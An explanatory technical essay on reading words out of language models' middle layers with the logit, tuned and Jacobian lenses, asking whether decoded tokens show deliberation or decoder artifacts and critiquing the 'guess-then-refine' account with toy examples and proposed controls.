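# Do words decoded from a language model's middle layers show deliberation or decoding artifacts?

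## How words are read out of a middle layer, and what deliberation would require

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Almost all such models are transformers, which compute these probabilities through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. Between the layers there are only long lists of numbers. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) showed a way to turn those numbers into words with little computation. The words are often sensible, but they often differ from the ones the model finally produces. For a text that breaks off at "model with 175", the method gave "million" in the middle layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but the model's final choice was a comma.

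A word decoded from a middle layer could be an option that the computation weighs against others, a result that the next step needs, information that sits unused in the model's state, or a by-product of the decoding. Saying that GPT-2 considered "million" and then dropped it assumes the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses similar wording in the caption to its drawing of the method, which refers to tokens the model is "considering" in mid-computation. Its main text is more careful and treats a decoded token as, at most, information that someone can recover from the model's state.

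### Layers, the residual stream and the unembedding

For every token of its input a transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). At the bottom of the stack this vector encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer reads it, computes an update and adds the update on:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is everything that layer computes. Each layer uses attention to fetch information from the vectors at earlier positions in the text, and a small network to process each position separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because layers only add to this sum, whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

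At the top of the stack the model turns the vector back into words. It rescales the last vector to a standard size, a step called normalization, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row with the vector, number by number, and summing gives that token's score. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, which makes them probabilities:

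$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L))$$

Each token has a vector, its row of $W_U$, and the token's score measures how far the state points along that vector. GPT-2 has 50,257 of these vectors in 1,600 dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles to one another. A state that points along one vector therefore also points partly along others.

Each pass through the layers produces one new token. The model then appends that token to the text and runs again to produce the next, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, a paper on a teaching tool for non-specialists. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering spreads the work over many passes and leaves a text that anyone can read. Words decoded from a middle layer come from inside a single pass, where there is no written reasoning to read.

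### Three ways of decoding a middle state

The vector in the middle of the stack has the same length as the vector at the top, so an experimenter can simply apply the last step early. That is all the logit lens does:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The output, or readout, is a ranked list of tokens for one layer at one position. In nostalgebraist's grids for GPT-2, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, the layers above them gave words of the right grammatical kind, and later layers gave something close to the final answer. After "GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" at some layers before the correct "oregressive" ranked first. nostalgebraist called these words "guesses" and wrote about what the model "believes", but cautioned that the lens shows only some of what is going on.

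As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the final vector equals $h_\ell$ plus the updates of all later layers, and the logit lens sets those updates to zero. It therefore shows what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. Ordinary training does not optimize that output, but nostalgebraist offered two reasons why it is often sensible anyway. Layers that add to a running sum tend to keep the same coordinates throughout, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees a sensible output, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same final outputs, while the logit lens would return gibberish.

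Real models depart from the pattern. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, two openly available models, the top word was often just the input token. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged the logit lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the model's own. The gap was 4 to 5 bits in most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between a model with 160 million parameters and its relative with 12 billion. They noted that the lens's successive readouts drift in a direction an observer can predict beforehand, which the beliefs of a rational agent responding to evidence would not do.

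A readout can also miss a word that the model has access to. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and later starts the phrase again. The model completed the repetition correctly, but "plasma" ranked far down the readout until the very last layers, even though the information was available at least at the earlier position.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues starts from the suspicion that different layers write in somewhat different coordinates. For each layer they fit a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ that translate the middle state into the format of the last layer:

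$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution. KL divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The lens therefore learns to predict the model's final output from its state at layer $\ell$.

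The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output. If a middle state contains "Mars" and the prompt is one where Mars leads to the answer "red", this training favours a lens that prints "red". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports that on such a prompt the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38 percent of the model's depth onward and ranked "Mars" lower. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that in the first layers the tuned lens also leans towards the most common words of the language.

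Directions in the residual stream that affect the tuned lens's readout also tend to affect the model's output. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affected the readout, erased them one at a time from the model's own state, and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, influence on the lens and influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens relies on directions the model uses, but weaker evidence that the model uses the decoded words, since a direction can strongly affect the output without representing the word the lens decodes.

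Gurnee and colleagues replaced forecasting with derivatives. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case it records how much each number of the final vector changes when someone nudges each number of the middle vector by a tiny amount. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages such tables over a thousand text samples, over positions $t$ in each text, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onward at which the nudge could have an effect:

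$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. In its general form, the formula addresses a causal question: if the state held slightly more of what it now holds, which words would the model become more likely to produce, at this position or later, in a typical text?

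Neel Nanda, who reviewed the paper at Anthropic's invitation and replicated its core claims on another model, explains how the method differs from the tuned lens in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). In Nanda's account, a regression picks up everything that tends to follow once a model's state contains "basketball", including associations that later layers have yet to compute. An infinitesimal change to the state is too small to trigger those associations, so the result is closer to what the state currently contains. Nanda's example also shows why later positions matter. Right after "Michael Jordan", the word "basketball" is unlikely to be the next token but likely to appear soon.

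Averaging has side effects of its own. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. They show that the strength with which the lens transmits a direction $v$ is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J_\ell\, v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect that a nudge along $v$ has at the last layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is high when the effect stays steady from one token position to the next, as the topic of a document does, and $\rho_c$ is high when the effect is the same in different texts. A direction that raises "Paris" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half would average to zero, even if the model relied on it heavily. According to *Short Horizons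 and Sparse Concepts* (2026), most of the sensitivity is at short distances and at a few positions, so the long stretches of text in between contribute little to the average over positions.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's own next token at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. On six sets of prompts with a known unspoken intermediate, the J-lens found the intermediate most reliably and the tuned lens least. Two lenses can therefore print different words for the same state without either malfunctioning, because predicting the next token and finding an unspoken intermediate are different tasks.

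### A toy example

A decoder can print a word that nothing in the model represents, even with only two dimensions and three tokens. This example omits normalization and uses three token vectors of length 1: France (1, 0), Paris (0.8, 0.6) and Rome (0, 1). Suppose an earlier layer has written only France, at strength 2, so the state is (2, 0).

| Token | Vector | Score in state (2, 0) | Probability | Score after removing Paris | Probability |
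|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | 2 | 55.4% | 0.72 | 59.8% |
| Paris | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 37.1% | 0 | 29.1% |
| Rome | (0, 1) | 0 | 7.5% | −0.96 | 11.1% |

Paris receives about 37 percent, all of it because the Paris arrow points in a similar direction to the France arrow. Each unit of France therefore adds 0.8 units to the score for Paris.

An experimenter who takes the 37 percent as evidence that the model is using Paris might test this by deleting the Paris direction, which means subtracting the state's component along it. The component of (2, 0) along Paris is 1.6, and (2, 0) − 1.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.72, −0.96). France's score drops from 2 to 0.72, so any later layer that reads France out of the state gets about a third of the signal it had. If the answer depended on France, it may well change, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model was using Paris. The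 new readout would not expose the mistake, because the other scores also fall and France's share rises slightly.

Deleting one direction from a state that lies along another removes a fraction equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, here 0.8² = 0.64.

The problem gets worse if we add 1.5 units of Rome to the state, which then becomes (2, 1.5), exactly 2.5 times the Paris vector. Paris now scores highest in the readout, at 2.5, compared with 2 for France and 1.5 for Rome. We can't tell from the vector alone whether the model has stored two candidates, France and Rome, or only Paris. We would have to know how earlier layers wrote the vector or how later layers read it. Such exact coincidences become unlikely with thousands of dimensions, but partial ones remain because there are far more tokens than dimensions.

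Gurnee and colleagues handle overlap with a second reading method, sparse decomposition. Instead of scoring each token on its own, they look for a small set of token vectors that, with positive weights, add up to roughly the state. For (2, 0), the procedure returns France with weight 2 and no Paris. The weights have to be positive here because 2.5 Paris minus 1.5 Rome also equals (2, 0). For (2, 1.5), it would return Paris alone, regardless of what the earlier layers had encoded.

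Nanda raises a version of this worry outside toy examples, for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The vector for Paris might be close to the vector for France plus a general direction for capital cities. Editing the France vector would then partly edit Paris too, and an experiment that seemed to show the model reasoning in two steps would have shown only a single addition. Nanda thinks this is unlikely to explain the published results, because editing the country works better than editing the capital in the middle layers.

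### Four readings of a decoded word

When a lens prints "Paris" for a middle layer, four different states of affairs could lie behind it.

1. The word is a projection artifact. It ranks high because of the decoder, or because its vector overlaps with something else, as Paris does in the state (2, 0).

2. The word is decodable but unused. The state does represent Paris, and nothing that happens afterwards in this task depends on it. Layers compute many things in case they turn out useful: by Nanda's account, a model that reads "Michael Jordan" looks up the sport and also the city, before any question has called for either.

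3. The word is a used intermediate. Later layers read Paris and compute something from it, perhaps the river that flows through the city. Change Paris to Rome in the state, and the answer changes from the Seine to the Tiber.

4. The word is an alternative that the computation weighs against a rival. Paris and Rome are both in the state as possible answers, and which of them comes out depends on a comparison between them.

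The same readout is compatible with all four readings, although saying that a model is "considering" a word suggests that it is weighing alternatives. Which reading applies to a word can also change with the task. Gurnee and colleagues could decode the name of a passage's language both in tasks where editing it changed the answer and in tasks where editing it had no effect.

A used intermediate is easy to mistake for an abandoned option. When a model uses "Paris" as a step towards the answer "Seine", "Paris" may show up at layer 20 even though it was never a candidate for the answer. Someone who sees "Paris" there and "Seine" at the end might wrongly say that the model first leaned towards Paris and then changed course.

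### Evidence that separates them

Decoding the same state with several lenses takes little compute. If a word appears under only one lens, its rank may come from that lens's particular map. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because all three lenses end in the same unembedding and so share the same overlapping token vectors. Agreement is also rare where it would help most. On a depth scale from 0 to 100, Gurnee and colleagues found that no two lenses agreed below about 33. Between 38 and 58, the J-lens began to show intermediates that the logit lens mostly missed. From 62 to 92, those two converged while the tuned lens kept showing the eventual output. All three agreed only in the last few layers, where they showed the next token. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, sensibly reads the logit lens only in the last ten layers and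 treats what appears there as evidence that information is decodable, not that it causes anything.

Learning about causes requires intervention. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts and copies a vector from one run into the other. Lincroft and colleagues use "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". When they replace the corresponding vector in the Colosseum run with the layer 20 vector at "Tower", the answer changes from Rome to Paris. This shows that the vector was sufficient to change the answer, but not which of its contents changed it. The logit lens ranked France first in the vector and Paris third, and the patch copied both along with everything else in it.

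A swap is finer. Gurnee and colleagues take the lens vectors of two words as the columns of a matrix $V$, work out how much of each the state contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the state alone:

$$c = V^{+}h \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the best-fitting pair of amounts, and $\sigma$ swaps them. In the toy model, swapping France and Rome turns (2, 0) into (0, 2). The pseudoinverse also corrects for overlap between the two words. For France and Paris, it finds the amounts 2 and 0, where the plain scores were 2 and 1.6. It does not correct for overlap with words outside the pair.

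Swaps are persuasive because we can predict the particular new answer they should produce. In the best-known case, the prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and exchanging "spider" for "ant" in the middle layers changes the output from 8 to 6. Crude damage to the state could easily make the answer wrong, but there is no particular reason the wrong answer would be 6. A successful swap is therefore strong evidence that later layers use that component as a representation of the decoded word. It does not show that "ant", or any other alternative to "spider", was a candidate before the experimenter made the swap.

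Ablation tests whether a computation needs a component by removing it. Barez and colleagues describe a form called amnesic probing, in which researchers find a direction in the model's state that predicts some property, project it out, and check whether performance suffers. They warn that even if performance doesn't change, the model may have been using the information, because it may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another route.

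When something does change, the toy example shows why the change needs a control. The usual control is to delete a random direction, which is a weak test because a random direction barely overlaps with the one under study. In Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, the random directions in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) had a cosine of 0 ± 0.02 with the direction under study, so deleting one of them left that direction almost intact. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared the two kinds of deletion for 472 pairs of a concept and a model, with ten random directions for each pair. Deleting the concept's own direction removed, on average, 66.3 percent of the separation between examples with and without the concept, while deleting a random direction removed about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The median ratio between the two effects was roughly 2,550.

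A large ratio of that kind rules out the objection that any push of that size would have the same effect, but it does little to answer the objection about overlap. In a 1,600-dimensional version of the toy geometry, deleting the Paris direction still removes 64 percent of France, while deleting a random direction removes about 0.06 percent. The effect of deleting Paris is about a thousand times that of the control, even though nothing in the example represents Paris.

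Better controls match the intervention in size, meaning, or both. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds random sets of features whose joint contribution to the residual stream is as large as that of the features under test. This separates the effect of which features are removed from the effect of how much is removed. *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?* (2026) deletes and injects a model's "dog" direction and compares the effects with those of the "vehicle" direction and random directions.

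Closely related concepts provide the hardest test of whether a deletion affects only its target. *MANCE* (2026), which presents a method for erasing concepts, tests it on photographs of faces by erasing the attribute "male" and checking what happens to other attributes. The five least related attributes, all with correlations below 0.05, are nearly independent of the edit, so they test little. The five most related are a harder test because they partly overlap with the erased attribute. Wearing lipstick, for example, has a correlation of about 0.78. For decoded words, a similar control for deleting Paris would be to delete France by the same procedure. If deleting France harms the answer more, the effect of deleting Paris probably came from its overlap with France.

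Interventions also magnify errors in a lens's directions. Nanda notes that a slightly wrong direction is tolerable when only reading a state. But ablating along it leaves part of the concept in place, and pushing harder to compensate also increases the error. A failed intervention with a J-lens vector is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

### What deliberation would require

The tests so far involve one word at a time, or one word and a substitute that the experimenter supplies, but deliberation requires at least two alternatives that the model itself generates. Deliberation can be defined purely by function, as a computation that represents at least two alternatives, compares them, and produces an output that depends on the comparison.

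The definition needs a narrower sense of "compares". The softmax at the end of every pass compares all tokens with each other, so on a loose reading every token a language model produces would be the result of deliberation. To separate deliberation from other computation, the definition must require an earlier comparison among items that the middle layers represent. Some later step must respond to how these alternatives stand relative to each other, and the output must depend on that response.

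The obvious experiment is to remove the leading candidate and see whether the other takes over, but a takeover shows only that there was a runner-up, not that the model compared the two. Suppose France scores 2 and Rome scores 1.5, leaving Paris aside. Rome can come out on top after France is deleted even if each word was scored separately. If a bland third word appears instead, that counts against Rome having been a live alternative.

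Changing one candidate's strength and measuring the other's is a more telling test. If later layers compare the candidates and suppress the weaker one, then weakening France in the middle layers should raise Rome above its previous 1.5 in the layers that follow. Strengthening Rome a little should also weaken France. If the two scores were independent, neither effect would appear.

Normalization, which the toy example leaves out, can produce the same result. A state with 2 units of France and 1.5 of Rome has length 2.5, so Rome scores 0.6 after the state is rescaled to length 1. Deleting France leaves only Rome's 1.5, which rescales to 1. Rome's score rises by two thirds without any interaction between the candidates. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to compare the gain with the gain after deleting something else of equal size, or measure Rome before the rescaling.

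Evidence for deliberation must meet three conditions, in order. First, both words must remain after controlling for overlap, or the state may contain only one item or a blend. Second, each word must be able to change the output. Third, changing one word must alter how later layers process the other, in the direction a comparison would predict. A model could meet the first two conditions but not the third, and its readouts would look the same as those of a model that met all three.

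Deliberation in this sense does not require subjective experience. A chess program that scores two moves and plays the better one meets the definition, whether or not it feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues make the same distinction for their own, larger claims. They study whether information in a model is available for report and reasoning, which they treat as a matter of function, and they take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

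## Common words in the first layers: guesses or a property of the decoder

The tuned lens mostly outputs very common tokens when applied to a language model's first layers, whatever the text is about. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* interprets these tokens as statistical guesses. In this view, the model has too little context at first, so it produces words that are frequent in the language overall, and later layers replace them with words that fit the context. The paper calls this "guess-then-refine", credits the idea to *interpreting GPT*, and adds the measurements that the earlier work lacked.

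The measurements are clear, but it is much less clear whether the model or the lens produces the guesses. Because of how it is trained, a tuned lens would output common tokens even if the first layers contained no guess.

### Ten tokens fill most of the first layer

The study covers the open models GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. It sorts each model's vocabulary into four buckets by how often each token occurs in English Wikipedia.

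| Bucket | Share of all tokens in the corpus |
|---|---|
| The 10 most common tokens | 23–25% |
| The next 90 | 16–20% |
| The next 900 | 16–21% |
| All the rest | 35–40% |

They then gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the tuned lens's top token at every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. In Llama3-8B the figures were about 57 and 30 percent, and the other two models showed the same trend. Tokens in the rarest bucket made up only about 10 percent of the top tokens in early layers and roughly four times that share at the end.

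The study also measures the decision flip rate, which is how often a layer's top token differs from the model's final choice. For first-layer tokens from the most common bucket, the rate was about 80 percent in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. For those from the rarest bucket, it was close to 100 percent. The study concludes that the early tokens are guesses, which later layers revise heavily.

But a readout with no connection to the text would produce similar flip rates. A lens that printed "the" for every passage would match the model's final choice only when that choice was "the". In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens make up about a third of final choices, so a lens that always printed the same one of them would be wrong at least about two thirds of the time. A lens that picked rare tokens without regard to the text would almost always be wrong. High flip rates therefore show that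 the early readout is a poor predictor of the final choice, but not that later layers considered and rejected an earlier candidate.

The same problem affects a finding about parts of speech. When the model's final choice is a determiner such as "the", that word first ranks top in the readout around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. If the lens outputs "the" by default, it will match the model's final choice in early layers whenever that choice is "the".

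The paper acknowledges that frequency could explain this result, so it also examines facts whose answers span several tokens, such as "New York City". In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token of a three-token answer reached the top of the lens's ranking around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. A preference for common words would not easily produce that order. By layer 12, the lens's output therefore reflects something about the particular text, at least when the earlier tokens of the answer are already in place. Whether this is also true of earlier layers remains in doubt.

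### What a lens prints when a layer tells it nothing

Because training minimizes the tuned lens's average KL divergence from the model's final distribution, we can work out what the lens should print for a layer whose state carries no information about the next token. It can do no better than print one fixed distribution $q$ for every text. Let $p_h$ be the model's final distribution for a particular text and $\bar p$ the average of these distributions over all texts. The average loss splits into two parts:

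$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}(p_h\,\|\,q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}(p_h\,\|\,\bar p)\big] + D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

The first part measures how much the model's predictions vary from text to text and does not depend on $q$. The second part is zero only when $q = \bar p$. So the best readout of an uninformative layer is the model's average output, which in a well-trained model is close to the token frequencies in its training text.

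"The" makes up about 4 to 5 percent of the corpus. If the decoder gives "the" that probability for every text and gives every other token less, "the" will always rank first. In a statistic that counts only the top token, "the" would then make up 100 percent of the results, even though its probability is only about 5 percent.

A made-up example with 20 equally common texts shows how much the two can differ. For each text, the model's final layer gives 80 percent probability to a different content word and 5 percent to "the", and spreads the remaining 15 percent thinly over thousands of other tokens.

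| Token | Final layer | Best readout if the layer reveals nothing | Best readout if the layer rules out half the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The correct content word | 80% | 4% | 8% |
| Each other content word still possible | about 0% | 4% | 8% |

When a layer carries no information about the text, "the" tops the readout for all 20 texts. The model never outputs "the", so the flip rate is 100 percent. Once a layer carries one bit of information, enough to tell which half of the texts the current one belongs to, the content words overtake "the". The example shows the whole guess-then-refine pattern even though nothing in it represents "the" at an early layer.

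*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* points out that someone with no information about a text should guess one of the ten most common tokens, and it attributes this strategy to the model's own training. But that training scores only the final output, so it gives the model no direct reason to make such a guess decodable at layer 1. The tuned lens's training does score the decoded guess at every layer.

Real first layers carry some information. The state encodes at least the current token, and some tokens make the next one easy to predict, as "United" does for "States". When a layer has only partial information, the best readout is the average of the model's outputs over all the texts that produce the same state at that layer. This may be why a quarter of Pythia's first-layer top tokens fall outside the ten most common. This explanation fits less well with the fact that the rare ones almost always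 fail.

The logit lens, which requires no training, gives the opposite result on the same activations. In an appendix, the study reports that common tokens are a minority of the logit lens's top tokens in early layers and that the rarest bucket dominates. The study attributes this to the logit lens's well-known failure on early layers and adds that the rarest bucket contains the most tokens. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since a token picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would fall outside the thousand most common tokens 98 percent of the time.

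If that explanation is right, the rare tokens come from the decoder. The common tokens might too, because a trained lens can produce them with just as little information from the hidden state.

### Three controls

The authors considered the possibility that their lens was responsible, and they offer three arguments against it.

In one check on Pythia-6.9B, they averaged the probability that each lens gives to each token over many texts and compared it with the final layer's average. The tuned lens matched it closely, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers. They conclude that the tuned lens does not place extra probability on common tokens.

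That much is true, but a lens that ignored its input would pass the same test. In the made-up case, the uninformative readout gives "the" 5 percent on average, exactly as the final layer does. Training pushes every tuned lens towards this match. If a lens could adjust the score of each token by a separate constant $c_v$, the slope of the loss with respect to that constant would be

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial c_v}\,\mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}(p_h\,\|\,q_h)\big] = \mathbb{E}_h[q_h(v)] - \mathbb{E}_h[p_h(v)]$$

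where $q_h$ is the lens's distribution for a text. Training would stop changing the constant only when the two averages were equal. A real tuned lens has one adjustable constant per dimension of the state instead of one per token, so its match is only approximate. Belrose and colleagues use this very equality as their definition of an unbiased lens, and they report that the tuned lens comes much closer to it than the logit lens does. The check therefore rules out a lens that inflates common tokens beyond their usual share. It can't separate a lens that reads a guess from one that prints the average.

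The paper's second argument is that the effect fades in later layers. Every layer's lens was trained with the same loss, so the paper argues that a loss favouring common tokens would make them dominate at all depths. This counts against a crude bias that would push common tokens to the top whatever the state contained. But the fading fits both explanations, since the derivation above also predicts that the best readout moves away from the average as soon as a layer carries information about the next token.

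KL divergence gives more weight to frequent events, so the lens might have learned to decode common tokens well and others badly. The third control tested this by retraining the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most frequent top token in early layers.

What this result rules out depends on how they applied the cut, and their description fits two procedures. They may have down-weighted the positions where "the" was the target. That would rule out little, because the model also gives "the" some probability at many positions where another word is the target. In the made-up case "the" is never the target, so this down-weighting would change nothing.

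Alternatively, they may have down-weighted the term for "the" inside the KL sum at every position. The best fixed readout would then be proportional to $w_v\,\bar p(v)$, where $w_v$ is the weight of token $v$. With a weight of 1/1000, "the" would drop from about 5 percent to about 0.005 percent, below the average token in the top thousand. A lens that could output any fixed distribution would almost never rank it first. If so, the fact that "the" still appears is evidence against the simplest version of the decoder explanation.

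Even so, the guess may not be in the state. The tuned lens can't produce every distribution, because its fixed part is a single vector that passes through the model's unembedding. Tokens whose vectors point in similar directions therefore tend to rise and fall together. The other nine of the ten most common tokens kept their full weight in training, so if common tokens share a direction, a lens that learned to raise those nine would also raise "the". Cutting the weight of all the common tokens at once would be a stronger test.

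### A shared direction for common words

Smaller models do have such a direction. Kobayashi et al. (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied GPT-2 and BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanked-out words. In both models, the final normalization rescales the state and adds a constant vector just before the unembedding. In GPT-2 small, more common tokens tended to have vectors that lined up better with this constant (rank correlation 0.78).

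In GPT-2 small, one of the models tested, removing the constant raised the KL divergence between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training text from 0.14 to 0.83. The model then predicted rare words too often and common words not often enough.

In these models, part of the preference for common words enters at the end of the computation. For BERT base, Kobayashi and colleagues also measured the angle between this direction and the state before the model adds the constant. The average absolute cosine was 0.08, so the two were nearly at right angles. They concluded that this preference is absent from the hidden states and comes from the prediction head. This is nearly the reverse of the guess-then-refine picture, in which common words come first and context later displaces them.

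Their result leaves the question open for larger models. In GPT-2 XL, one of the four models in the guess-then-refine study, removing the constant raised the divergence only from 0.14 to 0.17. Most of that model's preference for common words must come from somewhere else, perhaps its weights or the states themselves. They also didn't test Pythia or Llama. Their work makes a shared frequency direction plausible in those models but doesn't show that the tuned lens uses one.

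The constant also affects the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization unchanged. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a forum post by a self-described beginner, reports that in GPT-2 the scores this constant gives to tokens correlate at 0.656 with the logarithm of the tokens' frequency. Subtracting those scores from the layer 0 readout of GPT-2 small worsened the median rank of the model's own next token from 43 to 910, so much of what looked like an early prediction had come from a fixed preference for common tokens.

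Another experiment in the post produced common words by damaging a decoder. The author set all but the largest 1 percent of the entries in a J-lens matrix to zero. The damaged lens scored better than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, while the intact one had scored worse at all 11. But across 60 prompts, the damaged lens produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. It scored better because common tokens are often nearly right. The model's states did not change, so the filler came from the damage to the decoder. This was a small project on a small model, but the result is easy to interpret.

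### The offset in the early layers

The tuned lens applies a matrix and then adds an offset $b_\ell$ that is the same for every text. If the common tokens come from this offset, they can't be guesses the model made about a particular text.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens and the logit lens assigned very similar directions to the same tokens, with cosines around 0.9, yet they produced very different words. When the researchers removed the tuned lens's constant offset, the KL divergence between the two readouts fell almost to zero, so its matrix had practically no effect on the readout at these depths. The tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of this offset, which means, in the researchers' words, that "it is ignoring the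 input".

This outcome is unsurprising given the original training recipe. Belrose and colleagues start every matrix at the identity and train for only 250 steps. If a layer contains little information that a linear map can use, training will probably leave the matrix close to the identity, but it can still reduce the loss by adjusting the offset to bring the readout closer to the model's average output.

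The offset is a learned constant that replaces the zero the logit lens uses for later layers' updates. It was added because those updates may be far from zero on average, and the model may depend on that average. To the extent that the offset captures this average, a first-layer readout of "the" shows what the rest of the network typically adds, even though it appears as the first layer's prediction.

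Nobody has reported the same test for the lenses in the guess-then-refine study. It would be easy to remove the offset from Pythia's first-layer lens and see whether the common tokens disappear. If Pythia's early matrices are also close to the identity, the lens without its offset will be close to the logit lens, which already prints mostly rare tokens on those activations. This is a good reason to expect the common tokens to come from the offset, but the Claude result is from a different and much larger model, and the 1,000-fold control still needs an explanation.

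Either way, the guess-then-refine account is right in one sense that its early readouts reflect the "information content" of the early layers. A lens trained to extract whatever a linear map can extract got little information about the next token from those layers. This is a fact about the model's states, though only about what a linear map can extract from them. It doesn't show that the states contain "the", because the lens would output "the" both for a state that encoded that word and for one with no information about the next token.

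The J-lens readouts in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers are mostly noise, and the J-lens vectors there are nearly at right angles to those of the other two lenses. The researchers leave open whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or contain such content in a form that averaging over so many later layers doesn't reveal.

### Causal checks on the tuned lens

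The strongest general evidence for the tuned lens comes from interventions. Belrose and colleagues ran two tests to check whether the lens relies on the same features as the model, since a trained decoder can pick up patterns that the model never uses.

The first test, which erased influential directions one at a time, gave the rank correlation of 0.89 between their effects on the lens and on the model. None of the directions tested at that layer had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. Such directions should have appeared if the lens had been relying on irrelevant patterns.

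The second test checked whether the effects on the lens and the model also went the same way. In Pythia 160M, it replaced the state's content along the ten most influential directions at a layer with content from a randomly chosen other text, then compared the change in the lens's distribution with the change in the model's. If the replacement made "dog" more likely in the lens, it should also have made "dog" more likely in the model's output. The tuned lens agreed with the model somewhat more than the logit lens did at every layer. For both lenses, agreement was weaker in the early layers, where the common tokens appear, than in the late ones.

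These tests are good evidence that the tuned lens's readouts reflect the model and not only the decoder. When the readout varies from text to text, the variation tends to follow features that influence the model. But neither test can show whether a word that the lens outputs for almost every text plays any role in the model.

The reason lies in how they removed a direction. Setting the state's component along it to zero can push the state outside the range the model normally encounters, so they set it to its average over the dataset instead:

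$$x' = x + P_u(\bar x - x)$$

Here $x$ is the state, $\bar x$ is the average state, and $P_u$ picks out the component along direction $u$. If that component is the same for every text, it already equals its average, and the formula changes nothing. They chose this method because a probe may use such a constant component as a hidden offset even though it carries no information about the input. The second test can't detect the effect of a constant component either, since exchanging one text's content for another's doesn't change what the two have in common.

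The choice is sensible for finding features that carry information, but it means that a constant tendency towards "the" in the first-layer states would have no measured influence, even if later layers depended on it.

To show that later layers use an early guess, an experimenter would have to change the guess and observe the predicted effect. For example, they could edit the first-layer state of Pythia-6.9B so that the lens prints "of" instead of "the". They could then check whether the model's output, or the readouts a few layers up, shift towards "of" more than they do after an unrelated edit of the same size. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* includes no such experiment for common words. It uses activation patching only on tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as multiple-choice questions.

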